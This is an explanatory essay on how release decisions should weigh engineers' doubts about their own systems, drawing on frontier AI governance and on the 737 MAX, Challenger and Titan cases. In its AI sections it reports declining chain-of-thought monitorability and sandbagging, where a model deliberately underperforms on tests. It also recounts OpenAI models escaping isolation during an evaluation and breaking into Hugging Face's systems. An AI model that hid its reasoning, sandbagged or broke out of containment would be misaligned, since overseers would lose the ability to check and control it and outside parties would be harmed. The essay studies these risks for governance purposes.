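# Developers' distrust of their own systems and what it should count for in release decisions

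## What counts as distrust of one's own system, and how are release decisions made?

Engineers and other staff sometimes say they do not trust a system they helped build. They say it in private messages, staff surveys, resignation letters and formal dissents, and a manager, regulator or accident investigator then has to decide how much weight to give it as evidence. Aviation, spaceflight and medical device companies have long faced this problem, and some doubts came to light only after people had died, as with Boeing employees' messages about the 737 MAX. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, now face it too, because they do most of the work of deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use.

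Such statements are often hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three of its safety researchers. A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading." Monitorability is how easily an overseer can catch a model misbehaving. It depends heavily on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

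Those seven words could be about a particular model that has begun to show less of its reasoning, and Korbak had worked on the cause of such a drop in OpenAI's Astra-class models. They could also be about a safeguard, since the model may behave well while the monitors meant to catch misbehavior have less to read. Or they could be about the training, in which case the next model will probably have the same problem. The letter also asks OpenAI not to do anything that reduces monitorability further, which hints at some doubt about whether its leaders will hold back, and it adds that the industry as a whole does not yet know how to build and deploy unmonitorable models safely. A committee that had to decide next week whether to release one model would need to know which of these concerns was meant.

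### What the doubt is about

A stated doubt is a lack of confidence in a system, expressed by someone who helped build, test or run it. The doubt may be about the product, its safeguards, the process that produced it, the company's leadership, or the technology as a whole. Doubts about the product, its safeguards or its process bear directly on whether a given version should ship, but even serious doubts about leaders or the technology mostly do not.

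Doubts about a model are easy to confuse with doubts about its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. An employee who thinks the underlying model knows too much about viruses has a doubt about both versions. If the employee worries only that users can get round Fable's safeguards, better safeguards would resolve the doubt without any change to the model.

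A doubt about process, such as "We rushed the tests," is less direct because it doesn't describe a defect. But rushed tests make an undiscovered defect more likely, and the doubt applies to this version because this version went through those tests.

An employee who believes that executives will put profit before safety would say so whether the current model was good or bad, so her belief does not help anyone tell which it is. Her worry also calls for a different remedy, such as an outside reviewer or a change in who decides. Someone who thinks that nobody should build machines smarter than people may be right, but he would vote against every frontier model, so his vote is not evidence about this one in particular. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They seem to have been concerned about the speed of the whole field, so it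 would be a mistake to count them as 394 votes against a product.

Distrust of a leader is also a doubt about process, and bears on the release, if it rests on something the leader did to this version, such as cancelling a test or leaving a bad result out of a report. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who distrusts the management what the management did this time.

In this classification, the October letter is mainly about process and leadership. Its writers worry that staff are now afraid to raise concerns, and they want outside auditors to keep their access. They don't name any model that OpenAI should withhold.

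### Kinds of doubt

Developers can doubt a system's safety or its capability, and the two doubts can have opposite implications for release. Safety doubt is doubt that a system, or the safeguards around it, will avoid causing harm. Capability doubt is doubt that a system can do a given task, and this doubt is reassuring when the task is dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly relies on capability doubt. The company judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from able to fully automate research and development, and rated the risk from automated research "very low". Staff who doubted the model's ability as a scientist were in effect supporting that rating.

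Doubt about a model's capabilities is reassuring only if it is correct, and a model might deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The same Anthropic report considers whether sandbagging could have distorted its findings. Capability doubt and safety doubt also coincide when the task is protective. For example, someone who doubts that a filter can recognise a request for help with a weapon doubts both the filter's capability and the product's safety.

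People also express distrust through their actions. An engineer may decline to ride in the vehicle, a programmer may keep an AI agent off her own computer, or a manager may refuse to sign the certificate. People usually give something up by refusing, so refusals are harder to dismiss than casual complaints. But a refusal alone doesn't show the reason for it, and the programmer may simply find the agent slow. Ordinary use of a system is weak evidence of trust in it. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and data generation, but they did so under monitoring and security controls, so their use shows at most that they trusted the model under those conditions.

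It also matters whether employees volunteered their doubts or were asked for them. When doubts are volunteered, the number of people who could have spoken and did not is usually unknown. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources for a report on unreleased models, and two dozen out of thirty would mean something very different from two dozen out of several thousand. Elicitation means asking people for their judgements by a set procedure, often as probabilities, so the number of people asked is known. It can also establish how strong each person's doubt is. Conversation rarely does this, since one person who says "I don't trust it" may have a one per cent chance of disaster in mind and another an even chance. Elicitation aims to measure insider confidence, which is how likely people inside the developing organisation think it is that a system will behave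 acceptably in use. Its drawback is that employees are answering a question from their employer, which may affect what they say.

### How a frontier AI company decides

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing severe risks from its own models. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The details vary by company, but the release decision runs roughly as follows.

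The developer's staff, sometimes with outside organisations, first test the model. They measure what it can do in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and hacking, observe how it behaves when it has a chance to get round a restriction, and try to break its safeguards.

The company then compares the results with risk thresholds it wrote beforehand. A threshold is usually a level of capability that triggers stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and its release required stronger safeguards.

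Applying a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if models could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. No single test settles either question, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will.

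A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to produce something similar, but for AI it remains mostly a plan. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the same rigour hard to reach. Anthropic writes risk reports, which cover its models' capabilities, the protections in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. These reports come out every three to six months and cover the company's activities as a whole, so a particular release may well fall between two of them. Each new model comes with a system card containing test results, and a public model significantly more capable than those already analysed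 also needs its own published risk analysis.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety. This limitation bears on the value of insiders' doubts. An engineer's unease has no obvious place in a safety case if no test result supports it yet.

The last step is approval. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints board members. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards to the top executives,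 and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions.

Staff opinion plays a modest part in this sequence. At Anthropic, it takes the form of internal criticism of the draft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists consultation with internal and external experts as one of many sources for risk assessment, alongside model evaluations, literature reviews and market analyses.

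### Gates and advisory signals

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before the company may release or use it. An advisory signal is evidence that decision-makers must look at but may override. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains both. The gate is OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The advisory signal is the Safety Advisory Group's view of which safeguards would be enough, which the leadership can reject. The gate is therefore weaker than it first looks, because the leaders who can reject the advice in effect also decide what "sufficiently" means.

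Anthropic's internal criticism is advisory in the same sense. The policy requires the board and the Trust to approve the risk report themselves in one special case, when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the idea that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust also receive the internal feedback along with the decision. This gives ordinary advice more force than the word "advisory" suggests, because they can ask executives why they overruled their staff.

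### Use inside the company is a decision too

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It normally comes before external deployment. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 to its own staff before anyone outside the company had it, as it had with its other frontier models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards takes place between stages. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment. Once employees use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI regards that step as a large change in risk. Harm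 can also occur before any deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a security evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company; the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

Outsiders see little of this. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. OpenAI's staged reviews improve on that, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found policymakers and the public poorly equipped to measure the risks. Users of a public model notice faults and complain, and the company often fixes them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a model in internal use faces no such outside pressure, even though decisions about it shape the systems that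 the public gets later. Anthropic's risk reports do cover internal deployments since the previous report. The company also allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so the public account can appear after the model is already in use.

Employees are almost the only people who see what an internally deployed model does, so their doubts probably deserve more attention at that stage than after a public launch. "We should not release this" is also an incomplete opinion, because it leaves open whether the company should keep using the model itself. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

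### Builders as witnesses

Builders are worth listening to mainly because a test covers only what somebody thought of and had time to run. The people who made the system know which defects they patched without understanding them, which shortcuts they took to meet a deadline, and which components nobody has tried under realistic conditions. Korbak and colleagues claim that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Korbak's own work makes this flattering self-description believable. He had looked for the root cause of the fall in monitorability in Astra-class models, which an outsider with no access to the training could hardly have done.

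Working closely on a system also has drawbacks. An engineer knows her own component thoroughly but much of the rest only secondhand, so she may be alarmed by a flaw that another layer of protection would catch, or miss one that sits between two teams. Her interests can also affect her judgment. The three letter writers had just lost their jobs and were partly defending their own conduct. They could support their technical claim by quoting Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had publicly called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The letter contains no such support for their account of why OpenAI dismissed them, so a reader should treat that account as one side of a dispute. Employees who remain have a salary, shares in the company and a launch they have spent months preparing, which mostly give them reasons to express confidence,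 so that confidence needs as much scrutiny as a dismissed colleague's doubts.

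## What did Boeing employees say about the 737 MAX before it crashed?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner dating from the 1960s, on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

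Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. On any given flight, it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. A false reading set MCAS off more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Boeing had not told the vast majority of MAX pilots that the system existed. It had also worked hard to ensure that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX with only "Level B" training, a computer course with no simulator sessions.

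Most of what is known about employees' doubts comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The staff already knew what had caused the crashes when they searched those records, so they could easily spot the questions that turned out to matter. Nobody has counted the questions that employees were equally worried about but that had good answers.

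### Engineers' questions about MCAS

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a simulator exercise in which the stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controls, moved without the pilot's command during a turn. One pilot, with some teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as hazardous or raise the rating to catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

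The higher rating would have been a strong argument for a second sensor, because under FAA guidance the failure of one component should not produce a catastrophic condition. Boeing settled on a rating too low to require one. It recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four employees authorised to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed or received them. Boeing told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that it could find no record of anyone sending the documents to the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing to send them. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer during its development, learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020.

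In July 2014 Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who dealt with the FAA over training, was working on pilot checklists with a colleague. Forkner wanted to present a technique for trimming the aircraft (adjusting the stabiliser so that the pilot need not keep pushing or pulling on the controls) as a basic, intuitive skill. His colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied on automation. "Probably true," Forkner replied, but he thought the Level B goal left them no choice. They were not discussing MCAS, though Boeing's later case for MCAS also assumed that pilots would handle the trim correctly. The exchange would have given an FAA official who saw it good reason to doubt that a computer course was enough.

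On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether some check existed. This was the question closest to the eventual cause. The engineer was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. Three months later Boeing made MCAS more powerful, allowing it to operate at lower speeds and raising the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

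In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. The engineer who had asked about the sensor recommended entering the problem in Boeing's formal tracking system, and a test pilot did so. Another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. On 22 June participants in a review meeting decided that other systems would also react to a faulty sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

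Boeing later told the committee that technical experts and pilots had considered the problem and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. That account is fair, which makes the case more troubling. The engineers raised their concerns through ordinary channels and qualified people answered them, but the answers depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had not properly tested. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests had never examined how crews would respond amid all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

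The concerns also did not reach the people who made the decisions. When Teal approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing recorded its reasons for dismissing the danger of repeated activation in an email summarising the June meeting but, by its own later account, never in the formal certification records. Few people at the FAA were examining MCAS. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring more certification work and training. An authorised representative approved the plan. The FAA then gave Boeing the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017.

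None of these engineers wrote that they distrusted the aircraft. A regulator reading the June emails would have seen competent people asking sensible questions and getting confident replies, and a search for expressions of alarm would probably have missed these emails. Checking the replies would have helped, since a request for proof that MCAS shut down when its sensor failed would have exposed the error.

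### A safety feature that managers rejected

Some engineers wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system already on Boeing's 787. It estimates the aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite position and wind, when the normal instruments fail. The estimate also uses the angle-of-attack reading, so it can help reveal a faulty sensor.

In February 2013 a technical pilot objected that making the system standard would probably jeopardise Level B training. A Boeing engineering document of March 2014 nevertheless recommended it for the MAX, at the next suitable software update. According to a Boeing engineer's internal complaint, reported by the Seattle Times and the New York Times in October 2019, staff raised the idea three times with managers, who rejected it over cost and training. Teal made the final decision. In 2020 an engineer who had worked on the proposal told a Senate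 committee that, as he recalled, his manager had argued against it in 2015, saying "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

The engineer must have written the complaint after at least one crash, because it refers to criticism that follows "fatal accidents", although it often appears in accounts of the warnings Boeing ignored. Before certification, there was only a proposal to add synthetic airspeed, which managers repeatedly rejected. Managers reject safety proposals on every aircraft programme, sometimes correctly, so a regulator who learned of this one would have needed to ask what the feature was worth. That is still uncertain. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee thought that synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue about the failed sensor, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still lost control.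 The reason for the rejections was more informative, because it showed that Boeing was deciding which safety equipment to put on the aircraft based on a training target.

### The pilots' private messages

Most of the statements that made headlines came from private chats among pilots and simulator staff. In November 2016 Forkner, by then the 737's chief technical pilot, told a colleague about a simulator session in which MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me". He conceded that he was a poor pilot but called its behaviour "egregious".

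AIN's *Boeing Blasts Release of Messages about Max Sim Session* (2019) quotes Boeing's reply that the simulator software was unfinished, so Forkner may have been describing a fault in the simulator rather than the aircraft. Boeing also said that FAA staff had watched MCAS operate at low speed during flight tests from August 2016. But a separate FAA office set training requirements, and it did not learn about the more powerful version of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. In March 2016, within hours of the redesign's approval, Forkner had asked an official in that office to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign either.

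This is probably the private message that would have been most useful to the FAA before certification. The training group had provisionally approved Level B in August 2016, but a year earlier it had argued that several other new systems on the MAX might need simulator training, so it was not opposed to the idea. If the group had asked why MCAS was active in Forkner's session, it could have learned of the redesign. Forkner had strong reasons to avoid that question. He had written in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders".

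Boeing gave the chat to investigators early in 2019, but not to the FAA. According to Boeing (2019), it told the Department of Transportation about the chat on 17 October of that year and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee the next day. In the committee's *Chair DeFazio Blasts Boeing about Newly-Revealed Messages* (2019), its chair, Peter DeFazio, complained that Boeing had apparently held the chat for several months.

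In the best-known insult, a company pilot wrote that the aircraft was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Johnsson and Beene (2020), in *Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys*, date the message to 2016, before certification, while the website of the television station KVIA dates it to April 2017, a month after. If he wrote it in April 2017, it could not have influenced the certification decision. Even if he wrote it in 2016, the FAA would have had to find him and ask which part of the design he meant before it could act on the message.

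The exchange that people quote most as proof that Boeing staff feared the MAX took place in February 2018, nine months after airlines began flying it. One employee complained to another about a MAX simulator with 180 discrepancy reports against it at London's Gatwick site. He wrote that honesty mattered when lives were at stake, both on the aircraft and in training programmes. Then he asked, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't." His colleague answered, "No."

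The phrase presumably means an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator. The Daily Herald describes the exchange as pilots discussing the state of the simulators, and Roll Call's *Emails show Boeing employees derided FAA and worried about 737 Max simulators* (2020) also reads it as concern about the simulator. UPI (2020) paraphrases the question as asking about a jet flown by "a simulator-trained crew", which leaves out the faulty simulator and makes the remark sound like a criticism of the plane. The question concerned simulators and pilot training, not MCAS. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly never trained on his airline's MAX simulator, so its faults could not have misled him.

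Employees raised similar concerns in later messages. In April one wrote that the simulator was pitching a colleague into a stall and that the team had been trying to fix this for more than six months. In May another wrote that managers were pressing ahead "regardless of the danger". In a memo of 1 June, an employee blamed Boeing's impossible schedules and its choice of the cheapest supplier, and thought the company was repeating both mistakes on its next airliner, the 777X.

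A regulator who had seen these messages in spring 2018 could reasonably have inspected the simulators and asked how Boeing chose its suppliers, but nothing in the messages would have led directly to the sensor. Another remark from that year deserved more attention than the question about families, because it would have given an investigator something definite to pursue. An employee wrote that God had not yet forgiven him for "the covering up I did last year", which UPI links to an exchange of information with the FAA.

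Boeing gave this batch of messages to the FAA only in December 2019, according to its statement in World Airline News, *Boeing statement on employee messages provided to U.S. Congress and FAA* (2020). A Boeing official told Johnsson and Beene that a small number of employees had written them, mainly technical pilots and people developing and qualifying the simulators. The contents fit that account, so the messages are poor evidence of what Boeing's engineers in general believed. Boeing also maintained that its MAX simulators worked effectively and that the complaints dated from early in the simulators' service. The FAA said it found no safety risk in the messages that it had not already identified. But it reached that view in January 2020, more than a year after the first crash had drawn attention to MCAS, so its finding is little evidence of how useful the messages would have been in 2018.

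### Ed Pierson's warning about the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to report 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside, an exhausted workforce, and schedule pressure that was leading employees to bypass established procedures. He wrote that, for the first time in his life, he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", and he recommended a temporary halt to production.

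Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. At the meeting, Pierson pointed out that the military would stop work in such conditions. By his account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson took early retirement in August. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and spoke to a company lawyer. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, asking them to share his concerns with the accident investigators and the FAA. The board did not answer, and the second crash came less than three weeks after he wrote to them.

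Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the company had reviewed Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, but conceded that it had not changed the production rate. Muilenburg also claimed that Boeing had reported back to Pierson, which Pierson disputes.

Pierson (2019) testified that he had seen "a factory in chaos". Newspaper reports from September 2018 support him, describing tens of thousands of assembly jobs behind schedule. But the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that these production problems contributed to either crash. Pierson had no part in the design and did not know about the single sensor. The two aircraft that crashed appear to have left the factory shortly after his warning, so a halt in production would have delayed them, but they would still have had the same MCAS. His warning was specific and went to the right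 person, but it concerned a different problem from the one that killed people and came 15 months after the certification decision.

### Pressure on the staff who acted for the FAA

The authorised representatives were supposed to pass concerns like these to the regulator. The FAA depended heavily on them, because by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. That month Boeing surveyed employees in the unit that did this delegated work about undue pressure, meaning pressure from managers or colleagues that makes people give safety judgements that differ from what they believe.

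More than 520 people answered the survey, and 39 per cent of the representatives among them believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four-fifths of those reported more than one instance. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and the confusion of being both a technical expert for Boeing and a representative of the FAA.

The committee's account does not say how many people Boeing asked, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. If only half replied, and none of the rest had felt pressure, the true share would be about one in five. It could also be higher than 39 per cent if the people under most pressure were afraid to answer. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, not just the MAX. A representative who felt pressure may also have resisted it.

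Even with those reservations, this result was more useful to the FAA than any of the insults, because it bore on the reliability of every approval the agency had delegated. It also came four months before certification, just as the FAA was about to delegate the MCAS safety analyses. Boeing presented the findings internally, but Congress got them from a whistleblower. John Hamilton, then the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, later testified that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited and accepted its follow-up.

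After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In August 2020 it proposed a fine of $1.25 million over alleged pressure on employees who did safety work on the agency's behalf (Shepardson, Reuters). Two months earlier, Boeing had announced that a new organisation would centralise its investigations of safety concerns and undue-pressure complaints. A central office may well investigate complaints better, but the 2016 survey gives little reason to think that employees had nowhere to report pressure. When members of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39 per cent, he answered that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood the process for reporting it.

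## Do builders see failures coming?

Investigators read Boeing's internal messages because two of its aircraft had crashed. A fair test of builders' judgement must also include systems that worked despite their builders' doubts and systems that failed although their builders trusted them. The table sorts some well-known cases by whether the builders had doubts and whether the system failed.

| | The system failed | The system held |
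| --- | --- | --- |
| Builders doubted it | Space shuttle Challenger (1986); Titan submersible (2023) | Boeing 787, after a 2014 poll of factory workers; GPT-2, an OpenAI language model (2019) |
| Builders were confident | Therac-25 radiation machine (1985–87) | The shuttle's flight software, and most things in everyday use |

Some of these placements are debatable. The 737 MAX, for example, is hard to put in either row because Boeing's engineers raised relevant questions about MCAS but accepted incorrect answers.

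### Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. From December 1982, NASA classed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle.

On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit (−8 °C) overnight. They worried that the boosters' rubber O-rings would seal too slowly, because the rings have to seat within a fraction of a second of ignition and cold makes rubber hard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch,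 in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53 degrees (12 °C). Boisjoly inspected those boosters afterwards and found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

That evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

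Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch and photographs, until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch. A joint in the motor failed, and the seven astronauts died. Lund later testified that the group had drifted into trying to prove that the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove that it was ready to fly.

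This warning was about as good as stated doubt gets, because the engineers named the part, the mechanism and a temperature. Their doubt also separated this launch from others, since Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying at temperatures NASA had already experienced. A more general alarm about the seals had been much less informative. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal erosion, and Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger's. All six shuttles returned safely, so anyone who treated the constraint as a forecast of disaster would have been wrong each time.

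Even the specific warning was not proof. Only one of the joints failed in the cold and five others held, so no engineer could have shown beforehand that a given seal would fail. There were also other doubts about that launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, also raised the ice, along with bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters. Neither the ice nor the weather destroyed Challenger, and few accounts of the accident dwell on them.

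The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger never heard about the argument over the seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. They ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

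NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 39 per cent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been below one in a million.

This comparison makes the engineers look slightly better than it should, because Feynman was writing after the accident, when everyone knew that one flight in 25 had ended in disaster. The 110 flights after Challenger are a better test. One ended in disaster, close to what the engineers' figure implies. If the managers' figure were right, the chance of even one loss in those 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900. The managers' estimate looks poor in both comparisons, although NASA had redesigned the booster joint by then, so the later flights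 did not test quite the same machine.

The engineers were right about how often shuttles would be lost, but that doesn't show they knew what would cause the losses. Columbia broke up because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing. Feynman had examined the main engines and the electronics to see whether the boosters' problems were typical of NASA, and he mentioned that nobody had studied the orbiter or the external tank in the same way.

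His figures for the main engines also show that engineers disagreed widely with each other, so the divide wasn't simply between realistic engineers and deluded managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The engineers who built the engines thus put the risk some thirty times lower than NASA's engineers did. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine in 135 flights, but that record doesn't settle who was right. The chance of such a record was 64 per cent if the risk per flight was 1 in 300, and 99 per cent if it was 1 in 10,000.

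An outsider could have estimated a sensible failure rate without asking any insiders. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. This is a base rate, meaning how often systems of a given kind fail, estimated without knowing anything about the particular one. It would have been enough to show that the managers were wrong, but NASA needed Boisjoly and his colleagues to tell it that the 28 January launch was the one to worry about.

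Much of the managers' confidence came from flights that had returned with damaged seals. On one, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal with a cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion meant that the designers did not understand how the joint was behaving, and the next flight could be worse.

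### Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, built the submersible Titan to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

More than five years earlier, David Lochridge, then the director of marine operations, had inspected the vessel before the engineers handed it over to his team. In his report for OceanGate (2018), dated 18 January, he described visible voids and separated layers of carbon fibre in offcuts from the ends of the hull. He warned that repeated pressure changes might cause fatigue between the layers. He wanted a full non-destructive inspection, which examines a structure without cutting into it, before anyone dived in the hull.

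According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Lochridge listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. Many were mundane. A bracket lacked two of its four bolts, zip ties held some parts in place, and the cabin floor gave off toxic fumes when he set a sample alight. Rush met him for two hours the next day. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, an article on the company's safety culture, quotes Rush as telling him that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and that not everybody at Boeing gets to sign off.

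OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December. The agency had a backlog and never investigated. The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity for the government to step in early.

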